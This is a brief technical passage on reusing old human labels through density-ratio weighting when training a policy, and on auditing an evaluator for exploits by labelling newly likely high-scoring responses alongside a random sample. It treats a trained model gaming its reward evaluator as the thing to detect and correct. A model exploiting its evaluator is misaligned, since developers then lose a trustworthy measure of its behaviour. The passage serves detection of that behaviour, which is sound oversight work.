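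The developer can reuse old labels by weighting them by the density ratio between the new and old policies. Both policies assign a probability to every response, so the developer can calculate this ratio directly instead of estimating it. If the ratio is at most 2.7, then 10,000 reweighted labels are worth at least 3,700 new ones for estimating an average. After ten such stages without new labels, the same 10,000 could be worth less than one new label.

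The same probabilities can help the auditor choose which responses people label next. A new exploit would appear among high-scoring responses that have become much more likely since the last audit. The auditor should also label a random sample, because the targeted labels alone don't show how common the errors are. If the average score has risen since the last audit but the share of acceptable responses in the random sample has not, the developer should return to the last checkpoint where both had risen and repair the evaluator before training further.
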